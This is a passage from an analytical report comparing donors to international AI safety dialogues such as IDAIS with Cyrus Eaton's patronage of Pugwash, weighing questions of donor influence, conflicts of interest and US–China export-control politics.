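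Other contacts have drawn little controversy. In October 2026 Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. During the US trip, its leaders also discussed coordinated efforts to slow AI development. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, mentions no complaint about the visit or who paid for it, although two Republican lawmakers were by then investigating American companies that used Chinese AI models.

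The dialogues may have escaped these charges because they are small and little known. That could change. In May 2026 ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* carried a notice that Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers with a China background, which suggests it plans to do more in this area.

### Comparing the donors with Eaton

Cyrus Eaton campaigned publicly for better relations with Moscow and let newspapers treat the Pugwash scientists as his own. Tuna also speaks publicly about policy, though much more cautiously. She told Forbes that managing AI's risks would need coordination "across companies and across countries". Tallinn is better known as an advocate of AI safety. But neither seems to have claimed the IDAIS scientists as their own or asked them to endorse a proposal. There is no sign that the Packard Foundation campaigns publicly or lets the press treat the scientists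 as its own.

Andrew Forrest, whose foundation has paid for the Brookings talks, is the donor who most resembles Eaton, in his campaigning and his claim to have started the dialogue. Yet critics of AI safety donors seem to have given him little attention. They have criticized donors who have influence in Washington, whether or not those donors interfere with scientists. A donor to IDAIS could therefore behave impeccably towards the dialogue and still cause it trouble.

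A gift from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would raise harder questions than Eaton's money did. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for regulation and a slower pace of AI development. He would be funding a dialogue on a subject he was campaigning on, while his company sold the technology and employed some of the participants. The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* has already called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

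Moskovitz and Tallinn have no known ties to Beijing comparable to Eaton's ties to Moscow. Matsakis reported in 2023 that some of the new think tanks linked to effective altruism wanted tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* also says effective altruists tend to favour such controls. A Chinese scientist at IDAIS could reasonably ask whether the donor funding the meeting also funds people who want to restrict Chinese laboratories' access to chips.
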